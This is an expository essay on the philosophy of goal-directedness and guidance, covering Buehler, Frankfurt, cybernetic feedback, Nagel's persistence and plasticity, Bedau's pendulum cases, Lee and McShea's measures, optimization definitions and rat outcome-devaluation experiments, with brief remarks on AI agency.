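# What makes a process goal-directed: coordination, integration and compensation as marks of guidance, in people and in artificial agents

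## What it means for a process to be guided by a goal

A goal-directed process aims at an outcome rather than merely ending in it. Philosophers have long disagreed about what this aiming consists in. Philosophers of action, who ask what separates the things people do from the things that happen to them, have tied much of the dispute to guidance, the flexible steering of activities toward a goal while they are under way. People guide their searching and reaching, and spiders seem to guide their walking. It is harder to say whether a thermostat or an AI system guides anything, and judging such cases requires knowing what to look for.

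Denis Buehler's *Agential capacities* (2021) starts with three everyday examples. A birder stands still in the woods and shifts her attention across the treetops until she finds a robin on a branch. A barista leans to his right, reaches past the coffee machine and grasps a large mug. A pianist begins the sonata *Les Adieux*, playing the opening chords with her right hand and then bringing in the bass line with her left.

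These people all show coordination, which means that the activities of their parts fit together, both at one time and over time, so that they reach the goal. The birder keeps an image of the robin in mind, searches for a match and holds still, all at once. The barista bends his torso before he extends his arm. They also show integration, which means using information from many sources to carry out one activity. The barista's reach draws on sight and on proprioception, the sense of where one's own limbs are. The pianist relies on proprioception and hearing, and the birder relies on sight and memory.

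Compensation is adjustment that counteracts interference with the goal. If the bass is too loud, the pianist presses the keys with less force. If the mug slides off the shelf, the barista changes the path of his hand in mid-air. Interference can also come from within the agent. In *Explicating agency*, another of Buehler's papers, the birder suppresses an urge to stretch her legs because the movement might frighten the bird.

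The three features depend on one another. The pianist can soften the bass only because she is using what she hears, and softening it is one way of fitting her left hand to her right. Finding all three therefore provides less evidence of guidance than three independent features would.

Buehler adds that in basic cases, coordinating, integrating and compensating are part of what the person is doing, rather than additional acts. When a pianist plays a sonata, for example, balancing her hands is part of playing it. If the balancing were a separate act, it would need guidance of its own, and so on without end. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, sees a similar problem in explaining action by control and control by something the agent does, because the explanation is circular.

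### Three questions about one process

The birder, the barista and the pianist are easy cases because everything lines up in them. In harder cases three questions come apart:

1. Does the process have a goal, or only an outcome that it usually reaches?
2. Does anything steer it toward that goal while it runs?
3. Is the steering the agent's own, or the work of some mechanism inside the agent?

A pianist and a player piano, which runs off a punched paper roll, can both reliably produce the opening of *Les Adieux*, but what is a goal for the pianist is only the usual outcome for the player piano. If someone restrung both instruments so that every key sounded a different note, the pianist would hear the wrong notes, stop, and look for the keys that produce the right ones. The player piano would go on pressing the old keys. *Steering subsystems*, an essay on AI published on the forum LessWrong,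 makes a similar distinction between systems that actively pursue goals and systems whose behaviour merely tended to achieve goals during their training or design. It borrows a definition of agents from researchers at the AI company DeepMind: systems that would change their policy (roughly, their rule for choosing actions) if their actions had different effects on the world. The essay notes that this definition assumes the system accurately represents the change. That seems fair, since a pianist wearing earplugs might also keep pressing the old keys.

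Some philosophers doubt that there is a deep fact about whether a process is guided by a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes Daniel Dennett's view that it is appropriate to attribute mental states such as desires and intentions wherever doing so successfully predicts behaviour. Realists also require the right internal states, with the right contents, so the two sides could agree about every movement a system makes and still disagree about whether it has a goal.

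The questions of whether a process is guided, and by whom, go back to Harry Frankfurt's *The problem of action* (1978, reprinted in a 1988 collection of his essays). Frankfurt wanted to explain the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to him. He thought it depends on whether the person is guiding the movements as they occur. Most philosophers at the time held instead that a movement is an action if the right antecedents, such as an intention, caused it. Frankfurt objected that this view directs attention to what came before the action and away from the action itself.

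*Explicating agency* starts from a passage in which Frankfurt says that an account of action must explain what guided behaviour is, and must separately specify when the guidance belongs to the agent and not merely to "some local process going on within the agent's body". His example of a local process is pupils dilating in fading light. The dilation serves a purpose, and something in the body adjusts it to the light, but the person does not do it. Buehler lists plant growth and the transport of nutrients in the blood as further processes that are purposive without being anyone's action.

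In a passage that Di Nucci quotes, Frankfurt gives two conditions for behaviour to be guided by a goal. First, the behaviour must be subject to adjustments that compensate for whatever would otherwise throw it off course. Second, whatever explains the disturbance must not also explain the adjustment. A tilted shelf may explain why a mug slides, but it does not explain why the barista's hand changes direction. That requires an independent mechanism, in this case one in the barista. Frankfurt says that when a person is acting, the activity of this mechanism is the person's own guidance, but he does not say in this passage what makes it so, which still needs to be explained.

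Bianchi (2025), in *On Action and Integration*, objects that Frankfurt's statement of the problem conflates two contrasts, active with passive and active with inactive. A person is passive when something happens *to* them, as when a drop of acid burns the skin. They are inactive when something happens *in* them that only a part of them does, as when bone marrow produces blood cells. The pupils are an example of the second kind. The distinction matters in practice because a judge who has established only that nobody pushed the agent has not yet shown that the agent did anything.

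Frankfurt also held that the contrast between doing and undergoing is the same in spiders as in people. A spider acts when it scuttles across its web, but not when someone picks it up and moves it. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*, a set of lecture notes by Butterfill, uses this to argue that intention cannot explain the contrast in people, because spiders show the same contrast but neither deliberate nor form intentions. The notes suggest that the weakest step is the claim that the contrast is the same, and that seems right. Someone who ties agency to intentional action, as the standard view in philosophy does, can grant that spiders steer themselves but deny that this is what is worth explaining in people. But if Frankfurt is right, we can ask whether a creature or a machine guides what it does without first settling whether it has intentions.

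### What a mark is

Buehler calls coordination, integration and compensation "marks" of guidance. A mark is a feature typical of central cases, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the thing it marks. Flight, for example, is a mark of birds. Some birds, such as penguins, can't fly, and bats can, but flight is still a sensible thing to look for when deciding whether an animal is a bird.

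An earlier conference paper, Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention*, gives a more everyday example. A good mountain guide picks the peak, brings the map, rope and crampons, knows how to use them, and gets the crampons out when the party has to cross ice. She is just as much a guide on a dry summer path, where she doesn't need the crampons.

So what may a judge infer from finding a mark? Less than one might hope, because each of them turns up where there is no guidance by an agent:

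- Coordination: Butterfill's notes point out that a person's movements can be highly coordinated while the person is merely being swung on a rope.
- Integration: the brain binds the separate features of an object into one representation, and Bianchi observes that this is nothing the person does. A fear response to a snake combines cognitive, sensory and motor processes, and the person does not bring that about either.
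- Compensation: a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. Buehler mentions thermostats and the hormone system to show that a mechanism of correction does not by itself amount to anyone's guidance.

Even when behaviour is complex and looks purposeful, it can be unclear whether the agent owns it. Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, cites anarchic hand syndrome, a disorder in which a patient's hand apparently carries out complex actions that the patient does not own.

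A mark is evidence of guidance to the degree that guided processes show it more often than the unguided processes we might confuse them with. A thermostat corrects for one kind of disturbance, so a pianist who does the same gives little evidence of guidance. The evidence is stronger if the pianist corrects for a loud bass line, a sticking key and a page that blows shut, since few simple mechanisms would manage all three. Nobody has measured how often guided and unguided processes show these marks, so weighing the evidence remains a matter of judgment.

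The absence of compensation is even harder to interpret. Frankfurt describes a driver who lets his car coast downhill and never touches the controls because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. Frankfurt argues that the driver is still guiding the car, because he was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and in a position to do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci concludes that guidance requires the ability to correct but not actual correction. A lack of compensation in an undisturbed run is therefore almost no evidence against guidance. A lack of compensation after a disturbance is stronger evidence, but there are exceptions. Aguilar notes that ballistic actions are over too fast for the agent to affect them once they have begun, and they are still actions.

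### The order of the tests

A goal representation is an internal state that stands for the outcome aimed at and helps steer behaviour toward it, like the birder's rough image of a robin. Feedback is information about how a process is going that alters the process, as the sound of the bass line alters the pressure of the pianist's fingers. A perturbation is a disturbance that an investigator introduces to find out whether the process compensates for it. Perturbations matter because a readiness to correct, like the coasting driver's, cannot be observed until something goes wrong.

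It makes sense to ask first whether the process has a goal at all. A marble in a bowl also comes back after a push, so a test that looked only for compensation would count the marble as goal-directed. If the process does have a goal, the next question is whether a represented goal drives the behaviour. An observer can read many goals into the same movements, and only some of them, perhaps none, will correspond to anything that controls those movements. Finding no represented goal does not settle the matter, because some philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, hold that there is genuine agency without any mental representation.

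Perturbing a process to look for compensation, coordination and integration is worthwhile only once a goal has been specified, because compensation is always relative to a goal. If a barista's hand swerves toward the mug, the swerve is a correction if he wants the mug but an error if he wants the sugar. According to Buehler, these marks are produced in people by the executive system, which regulates perception, memory and movement for the task at hand. Knowing the mechanism helps when behaviour alone doesn't show whether a process is guided.

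The question of whether guidance belongs to the whole agent arises only after we establish that a process is guided. It needs its own test because a mere part of the agent can pass all the earlier ones. In Buehler's example, when someone picks up an apple, the motor system represents goal-states for the bend of a finger and the turn of the wrist, and many of those representations belong to the motor system rather than to the person.

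It is best to consider people before AI systems, because with people there are at least clear cases to check the tests against. With an AI system, an evaluator may have to start with scores based on behaviour, then look for the marks of guidance, and only then ask whether there is an agent doing the guiding. That last step is easy to skip. Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that systems become more agentive partly by having better ways to keep their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose, and that existing accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this. A system could pursue each of several goals competently without its parts serving a single purpose.

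## Telling goal-directed systems from systems that merely settle

One way to find out whether a process has a goal is to disturb it and see how it responds. In the mid-twentieth century, several scientists and philosophers hoped that this test would be enough, without asking whether the system has a mind. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the systems approach. Part of its appeal is that it applies to a woodpecker hunting for grubs, a guided missile and the system that regulates the water in a mammal's blood. It also explains their behaviour by ordinary causes, without supposing that a future outcome brings about the steps that lead to it.

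### Steering by the error

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. In negative feedback, the gap between a system's current state and its goal controls what the system does next, so as to narrow that gap.

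In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) built this idea into a classification of behaviour. They call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. They call active behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as aiming at a final condition in which the object has some definite relation to another object. A target-seeking torpedo's behaviour is purposeful in this sense, but a clock's isn't, even though its designer had a purpose, because its hands don't work toward any final condition.

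To apply the feedback test, an observer names the goal, looks for a signal that carries the error, and cuts or falsifies that signal while the process runs. If a torpedo steers by the sound of a ship's engines, silencing the engines should leave it without guidance. A clock has no such signal. A system can pass the test without reaching its goal, because feedback can itself cause a miss. A machine that corrects too strongly will overshoot, receive an even stronger signal from the other side, and swing wider each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, plainly trying to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

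Two of Rosenblueth and colleagues' own examples cause problems for their account. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for anything the frog does to alter the movement. They count the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, yet they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. These statements are consistent only if signals that arrive before the strike meet that requirement, in which case cutting the signal during the strike would not show whether it was purposeful. In the other example, a bird's soaring flight, the air supplies the energy, so the classification makes the flight passive, and only active behaviour can be purposeful. A hawk circling over a field without flapping would therefore have no purpose.

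### Persistence and plasticity

Other writers cared less about the mechanism and more about the route to the goal. According to Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Gerd Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must modify its behaviour with respect to its target. In 1953 R. B. Braithwaite suggested plasticity, movement toward the goal under a variety of circumstances, as the distinguishing feature. The philosopher Ernest Nagel later combined plasticity with persistence. His definitions, as Bedau reports them, translate into two tests:

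- Plasticity: start the process from several different places, or block its usual route. A plastic system still reaches the same end state.
- Persistence: let the process get under way and then push it off course, from outside or by changing something inside it. A persistent system adjusts and heads for the same end state again.

Every system has its limits, so a tester should also record how large a disturbance it took to defeat this one.

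Nagel's example is the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. Drinking raises the water level and sweating lowers it, and in either case both organs change their rates until it is back near 90%. The system is plastic because it can reach that level from above or below, and persistent because it compensates for what the animal drinks or sweats.

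The two tests overlap. Pushing a system to a new place is much like starting it there, and Lee and McShea note that persistence can be understood as a tendency to move toward the goal from any point. If a system's next move depends only on where it is now, it will tend to pass both tests or fail both.

### The equilibrium problem

A marble in a bowl also meets both conditions, persistence and plasticity. It ends up at the bottom wherever on the side you release it, even if you flick it while it rolls. A pendulum with some friction comes to rest at its lowest point however the wind pushes it. Nagel himself admitted that persistence and plasticity apply to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". Bedau's equilibrium problem is to find a condition that excludes the marble and the pendulum but keeps the woodpecker.

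If persistence and plasticity were enough for having a goal, marbles would have goals, and Nagel argued that the concept would then distinguish almost nothing. Bedau adds that broken systems would have the wrong goals. Suppose a thermostat with a faulty sensor holds a room at 30 degrees as reliably as it used to hold it at 20. Its goal would now be 30 degrees, and it would be working perfectly.

Another proposed solution is that a persistent and plastic system has a goal if people take an interest in its end state. Bedau finds this implausible because it would make all goals depend on the existence of humans, and there are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody. Wanting a marble to reach the bottom of a bowl also doesn't give the marble a goal.

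### Bedau's pendulums

Nagel thought the marble was too simple to be goal-directed. He proposed that in a goal-directed system the variables governing its behaviour are independent, meaning that within limits the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. It isn't clear which variables he meant, so Bedau considers five possibilities, S1 to S5.

S1 requires at least two independent variables to govern the system. This excludes the marble and the simple pendulum, but not a pendulum hung from a rubber band, whose length changes with the local temperature. It also doesn't exclude a pendulum hung from a balloon, which drifts up and down with the air pressure, changing the pull of gravity on the bob. Temperature and pressure can't be worked out from gravity alone, so both pendulums satisfy S1, yet neither seems any closer to having a goal. Almost every real pendulum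 has a length, mass or air resistance that varies a little, so S1 excludes hardly anything except the ideal systems in textbooks.

In the rubber and balloon pendulums, though, only gravity brings the bob back, whereas the kidneys and muscles both help restore the blood's water content. S2 therefore requires at least two independent *restoring* forces. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism each pull the bob back to its resting point, so the pendulum satisfies S2, but adding a magnet doesn't give it a goal.

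One could reply that gravity and the magnet aren't working together. S3 requires the restoring forces to be coordinated as well as independent, which excludes all three pendulums. Coordination is also one of the three marks of guidance in people, so this is the condition one would most like to keep. Bedau objects that some complex equilibrium systems satisfy S3 without having goals, though he leaves the examples to another paper. His more interesting objection is that S3 excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds directly only to the concentration of water in the blood. If the kidneys slow down, the muscles don't respond until that concentration changes.

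Responding to the same concentration could count as a kind of coordination, but then the magnetic pendulum would be coordinated too, because the restoring effects of gravity and the magnet both depend on where the bob is. A reading of "coordinated" strict enough to exclude the pendulum would also exclude the kidneys. Lee and McShea attribute something like this strict reading to Nagel, who they say denied that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed because it lacks parts that respond to each other. If that was his view, his own kidney example is a counterexample to it.

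S3 can't be saved by saying that the blood contains two goal-directed systems that happen to share a goal, because each would then have only one restoring force and S3 requires two. It seems better to give up S3 and let the presence of coordination count more for goal-directedness than its absence counts against it. The barista in Buehler's example bends his torso to prepare for extending his arm, but the kidneys regulate the blood well without preparing for anything the muscles do.

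S4 instead requires the forces that disturb a system to be independent of the forces that restore it. In a pendulum the two balance, so S4 excludes the rubber, balloon and magnetic pendulums. But they also balance in any persistent system that is working properly, so S4 excludes most goal-directed systems too. When an animal sweats more, for example, its kidneys remove less water, which is how the system regulates itself.

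Nagel amended the condition after criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. The amended version requires the variables to be independent apart from any balance the system itself brings about. Nagel's example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine, and as it speeds up they swing outward and partly close the steam valve. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because the two are connected only by the way the engine was built and not by a law of nature.

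Bedau replies that if we shatter the bowl, the marble no longer returns when pushed. So the balance in the intact bowl depended on how the system was put together as well as on the laws of nature. The marble therefore satisfies S5 for the same reason the governor does.

Bedau adds a sixth condition, taken from Robert Van Gulick, that the causal connection between the disturbance and the correction must not be simple and direct. He then challenges this condition with a pendulum that meets it because its causes are very indirect. A steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, over an electromagnet, and the whole apparatus hangs from the bob of another pendulum inside a gravity-free chamber. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature.

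This series of counterexamples can't rule out that some organisation of parts would be enough to give a system a goal. Each one relies on the intuition, which is hard to resist, that a particular addition couldn't give a pendulum a goal. But the same style of argument would show that adding grains of sand one at a time never makes a heap. Bedau refers to another paper for a general argument that no organisation of parts would be enough.

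None of Bedau's additions lets the pendulum register its error and then draw on a separate supply of energy to reduce it. The Watt governor does this, since its arms register the engine's speed and the steam supplies the energy to correct it. Bedau says in a note that analogous conclusions apply to accounts based on internal feedback, but he doesn't work them out there. His case against counting variables or lengthening causal chains is strong, but his case against feedback is much weaker.

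### What the goal is good for

Bedau himself thinks the marble fails to be goal-directed because its behaviour is of no value to anything. The woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and the people using the steam engine benefit from its steady speed, but a marble can settle without benefiting anything.

Bedau tests the idea by adding value to a marble in a bowl without changing the mechanics. In one case, a creature has an organ of balance that works like a marble in a bowl. In another, people put a marble in a bowl on a surface to measure how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble rolls as before, but it now has a function and belongs to a system with a goal. Bedau argues that the complexity added by the creature or the people doesn't explain the difference, because a solar system with many planets, moons and comets could also contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would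 need to have a goal.

Water is good for a plant, in his sense, if the plant has interests of its own, those interests don't depend on what anyone else values, and water promotes them. The vortex in a draining bathtub also needs water, but water isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex can't be better or worse off.

One objection to Bedau's theory, which links goals to value, is that the natural world contains no value. Bedau quotes J. Baird Callicott, who holds that observers project value onto things through their feelings. Bedau replies that his theory only links the two, so goals may have whatever status value has, whether real or projected. He adds that whether a plant is healthy is much less controversial than whether an act is just. This is a fair defence, but it makes the theory harder to use. Where people disagree about whether something has interests, they'll also disagree about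 whether it has goals, and pushing it off course to see how it responds won't settle the disagreement.

Another objection is that explaining goals by what is good is circular, since a long tradition in ethics explains a thing's good by its natural function or goal. Bedau points out that nobody has to hold both theories, and that concepts that explain each other can still be informative.

People pursue many harmful or pointless goals. Bedau addresses these in a note, where he says that value is necessary but not sufficient, then weakens the requirement so that the behaviour needn't actually be of value, because "an appropriate person might merely have believed or intended it to be of value". So a man who drinks a useless tonic for his health has a goal, because he thinks the tonic will do him good.

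That accounts for people who are mistaken, but it doesn't obviously account for a moth that flies into a flame, which gets no benefit and presumably doesn't believe it will. Bedau might say that steering by light is normally good for moths, as he says that the marble organ gives its owner good balance under normal conditions. A torpedo that turns round and chases the submarine that launched it is a harder case, because nobody benefits from what it's doing and nobody intended it. A defender of the value account can say that the torpedo's goal is still the enemy ship and that it has malfunctioned. Under the feedback test, its goal is the submarine, and the crew would probably find that answer more useful.

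The example of the tonic drinker also shows how much the note concedes. His behaviour has a goal because of what he believes about the outcome. Value comes in only as part of that belief, so a state of mind explains the goal-directedness that value was supposed to explain.

### Goals that are not there

People can also look for things that don't exist. Lee and McShea describe an objection that Israel Scheffler raised in 1959, the problem of the missing goal-object. Alchemists searched for the philosopher's stone and knights for the Holy Grail, but neither object could send a signal to correct the searcher's course. If goal-directed behaviour requires feedback from the goal, then these searches were not goal-directed.

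The objection applies to ordinary things as well as legendary ones. Suppose Buehler's birder searches a tree that has no robin in it. She scans the branches, holds still and ignores distractions just as she would if a robin were there. It would be odd to say that she has a goal only on days when there is a robin, since nothing about her is different on those days.

Douglas Ehring made a related point against Nagel in 1984. Nagel required a goal-directed system to be able to adjust itself to achieve its goal, but nobody can achieve an impossible goal. An alchemist who buys a new flask whenever one cracks is persistent, yet he has no end state that he keeps returning to.

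A defender of the feedback account can reply that the error signal needn't come from the goal itself. A birder looking for a robin could compare what she sees with her mental image of one, and the lack of a match would be an error signal. That seems right, but it locates the goal in the birder's mind rather than in the tree, and we can't tell from her path through the woods whether she has such an image.

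### Goal-directedness by degrees

More recent proposals no longer seek a sharp line between goal-directed systems and systems that merely settle. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, argues that thermostats, torpedoes, developing embryos and people looking for food share one organisation, in which an entity moves within a larger structure that directs it. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, call this structure a field. A sea turtle, for example, finds the beach where it hatched by tracking the earth's magnetic field. The field makes the turtle plastic, meaning that it can find the beach from wherever it starts, and persistent, meaning that it can correct its course however far it strays.

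Babcock and McShea's best example is the dung beetle, which rolls its ball of dung straight away from the pile so that other beetles can't steal it. Researchers found that the beetles steer by the Milky Way and lose their way when small shields mounted on their heads block the view of the sky. This experiment applies the feedback test to a live animal by cutting the signal during the process. Babcock and McShea conclude that the field directs the beetle, and that mechanisms inside the beetle play a crucial but supporting part. They accept, however, that a field is necessary but not sufficient. A pebble under the same sky goes nowhere because it lacks the beetle's internal mechanisms.

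Babcock and McShea also accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, but only minimally, because it is so simple. *Teleology and function in non-living nature* (Babcock 2023) likewise rejects the assumption that only living things can have goals. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree would answer Nagel's worry about a concept that applies to everything, provided we can tell a high degree from a low one. Simplicity can't be the measure, because Bedau's pendulum with the waterfall is complex. *Freedom and purpose in biology* (McShea 2016) offers the more promising idea that persistent and plastic behaviour arises when an entity is partly free to wander and partly directed by its field. *Living systems are targeted* (2025), a critique of the theory, describes it as modelling living things on artefacts, as by-products of their relations to fields.

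#### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea tried to put numbers on degrees. Their measure of persistence is how much more often a thing moves toward the goal than chance would predict:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Here N is the number of moves, G is the number of good moves, meaning those that bring the thing closer to the goal, and R is the probability that a random move would be good. On an open line R is 0.5. Walls and rules of movement change R, so the measurer has to know the surroundings. A thing that moves at random scores 0, and one that never makes a bad move scores 1.

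In one demonstration, a subject searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate marked with a grid. He started at the centre each time and moved one finger along the lines from point to point until he reached the source. He did this 40 times with the source in different places. When he was between one and two grid units from the source, 89 of his 136 moves were good (0.654). Given the grid and its edges, the probability of a good move at random was 0.379. His persistence at that distance was therefore (0.654 − 0.379) / (1 − 0.379), or about 0.44.

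The other demonstration used *E. coli* bacteria swimming along a channel toward a higher concentration of a chemical that attracts them. In one typical stretch, 13,748 of 26,303 moves were good. With R at 0.5, that gives a persistence of only 0.045.

Plasticity measures how directly something gets to the goal. Lee and McShea plot the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal, fit a line, and divide 1 by the slope. Something that always heads straight for the goal has a slope and a plasticity of 1. For the bacteria, the slopes were 1.401 and 1.994 for two positions of the goal line, which gives plasticities of 0.714 and 0.502. For the person, the slope was 5.673, which gives a plasticity of 0.176.

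So the person was more persistent but less plastic than the bacteria. Lee and McShea take this as a sign that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components. They warn against reading it as a comparison between species, because the set-ups were so different. The plasticity scores also call for caution. The bacterial scores cover only bacteria that reached the goal line in time, which favours short paths. The person's starting distance was measured in a straight line, but he had to move along the grid, so even a perfect searcher would have scored a little below 1.

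The measure also handles part of the person's results badly. He could feel the heat only from about four units away on average, yet his moves were better than chance farther out. Lee and McShea suggest that he was turning away from the edges to cover new ground, and they treat this as a bias that a better estimate of R would remove. But someone who works systematically across a plate to find a source he can't yet feel is surely pursuing his goal, just as the birder is when she hasn't found the robin.

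A marble in a bowl of honey creeps straight down to the bottom. Every move is good and every path is as short as it could be, so the marble scores 1 for both persistence and plasticity, far above the person and the bacteria. Treating the slope of the bowl as part of the surroundings, like a wall, would avoid this result, but then R is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Which treatment is correct depends on whether the bottom of the bowl is a goal, which is the question at issue. Lee and McShea acknowledge this limit. They offer no cut-off score, and they intend the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

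#### Targets, basins and perturbations

Flint's LessWrong essay *The ground of optimization* approaches the same question from computer science. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. To apply the definition, an investigator specifies the target set and the basin, then perturbs the system and checks whether it still moves toward the target set.

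His first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x, works out the slope of (x² − 2)², which is 4x(x² − 2), and moves a small step downhill. From a guess of 1 the slope is −4, and with a step size of 0.001 the next guess is 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program starts correcting from the new value. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if this happened.

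Flint overestimates the basin by taking it to include every number the computer can store, an easy mistake if nobody has tested the edges. If you overwrite the guess with −3, the program settles on minus the square root of 2. If you overwrite it with 100, the next guess is about −3,899, and later guesses grow rapidly in magnitude.

The definition does exclude systems that don't recover from a disturbance. If someone moves one of the billiard balls rolling around a table, they all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite nudged out of its orbit stays in the new one. The same reasoning excludes a frictionless pendulum, which Bedau counts among the equilibrium systems, because a push leaves it swinging permanently in a wider arc. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but water that is already outside doesn't tend to go back in.

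A ball in a valley counts as an optimizing system. *Defining optimization*, a research wiki, lists this as a general difficulty called "attractors as boring optimization", because most definitions of optimization include any system that starts in a basin and ends at its bottom. Flint accepts the result and distinguishes systems by their robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb and how large. He imagines adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, gravity alone leaves the ball stuck behind it, but the robot lifts the ball over.

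This is more useful than a single score because it helps a tester choose what to try. Pushing a marble harder or from another side only varies the same kind of disturbance, and the marble in honey will do very well however often the tester repeats it. A barrier is a different kind of disturbance, and it immediately distinguishes the robot from the marble. However, the count depends on how the tester divides disturbances into kinds, and there is no official list.

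In a comment on the essay, the user johnswentworth objected that some optimizers don't converge at all. A program could find the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation in one go, leaving no intermediate guess to overwrite. As with the snake's strike, the process would be over before anyone could interfere with it, so disturbing it couldn't reveal a goal.

### Finding where the goal is

A process that passes these tests reaches the same end state from a range of starting points and despite a range of disturbances. This is useful to know, especially for anyone who wants to stop the process. But a tester has to choose the end state before counting good moves or drawing a basin, and the tests can't show whether anything in the system aims at that state.

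They also apply to whole systems. Flint discusses a person who is working to make money and would fail without a liver. He thinks that asking whether the liver is optimizing for money makes no more sense than asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. In general, he argues, we can't expect to divide an optimizing system into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, and a tree doesn't divide that way at all. That may be right about trees, but to tell whether a person or a robot is guiding something, we need to find the guidance in the person or the robot, not just somewhere in a region that also contains the valley and the ball.

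Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, distinguish goal-directedness from self-directedness. On their view, the fields that make something goal-directed lie outside it, while its degree of agency depends on the number and depth of the fields inside it. So even on a theory that allows a marble to have a goal, having a goal isn't enough to make something an agent.

Flint's essay also calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change would send it toward a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory registers in a robot that carries a vase can make it carry the vase somewhere else, just as competently and around the same obstacles. A change that small generally won't send a ball to a different part of the valley. A tree is somewhere in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape would mean altering the genetic code in all of its cells.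 If a small change in one place redirects everything the robot does, it's reasonable to suspect that whatever was there represented the goal.

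## Testing whether a represented goal drives the behaviour

An experimenter can make a rat stop wanting something and then see whether the rat still works to get it, even though nobody can find the rat's representation of its goal and overwrite it. Psychologists who study animal learning have used this idea since the 1970s to tell whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome or merely does what has usually led to it.

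A standard case is a hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets. Under Edward Thorndike's 1911 law of effect, each pellet strengthens a connection between a stimulus and a response, until the sight of the lever is enough to set off a press, and the rat needs no idea of the food. Edward Tolman thought that the rat expects food and presses to get it. Watching the rat won't show which account is right, because it presses either way. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives a human version in which someone may flick a light switch because she wants to read, or only because she has walked into a dark room.

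In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a criterion for explaining an animal's action in terms of its mental states, which they restated in reply to critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). Under this criterion, such an explanation is justified only if experiments show that the action rests on a belief that it brings about an outcome and a desire for that outcome, working rationally together. Outcome devaluation tests for the desire by changing it, and contingency degradation tests for the belief by changing the facts it is about.

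### Spoiling the outcome

A devaluation test has three steps:

1. Train the animal to perform an action that earns a particular outcome.
2. Take away the opportunity to act, and make the outcome unattractive by other means.
3. Bring the opportunity back, withhold the outcome, and count how often the animal acts.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food, one for pressing a lever and the other regardless of what they did. By Nelson's account, the rats earned only 100 pellets, 50 for one press each and 50 for an average of nine presses each. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group.

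When the lever came back, the experimental group pressed less than the control group. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food they used to eat. The only difference was that the experimental group's pressing had produced that food. So the rats must have learned which food the lever produced, and how much they pressed must have depended on how much they now valued that food. The result was the same whether the two foods had come on separate days or in strict alternation within a session.

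### Why the outcome must stay away

To test whether a rat still wants the pellets, the tester has to withhold them. If the pellets came, a rat that pressed purely from habit would taste something nauseating and press less from then on. The tester would then mistake what the rat learned during the test for something it already knew.

In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed a lever as much as untreated rats while no pellets came, and less than untreated rats once the pellets returned. The second test alone would have made their pressing look goal-directed. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes a drop of this kind as the direct punishment of a habit. Researchers still run the test with pellets, but after the test without them, to check that the aversion took hold, because a rat that keeps pressing may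 simply still like the food.

Brain damage can also affect one of the two tests and not the other. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports that lesions in a region involved in taste weakened the effect of devaluation, but only when the food was absent. We'd expect this if the region helps a rat remember what a food is worth, since a rat with the food in its mouth doesn't have to remember.

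A rat can also fail the test because it hasn't yet discovered that its tastes have changed. Making rats thirsty instead of hungry changes what they do, but only if they have previously tried both the sugar solution and the food pellets on offer while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who makes this switch, expecting it to change how much the rats want the sugar solution. If their behaviour stays the same, the researcher may conclude that they have no desire for it.

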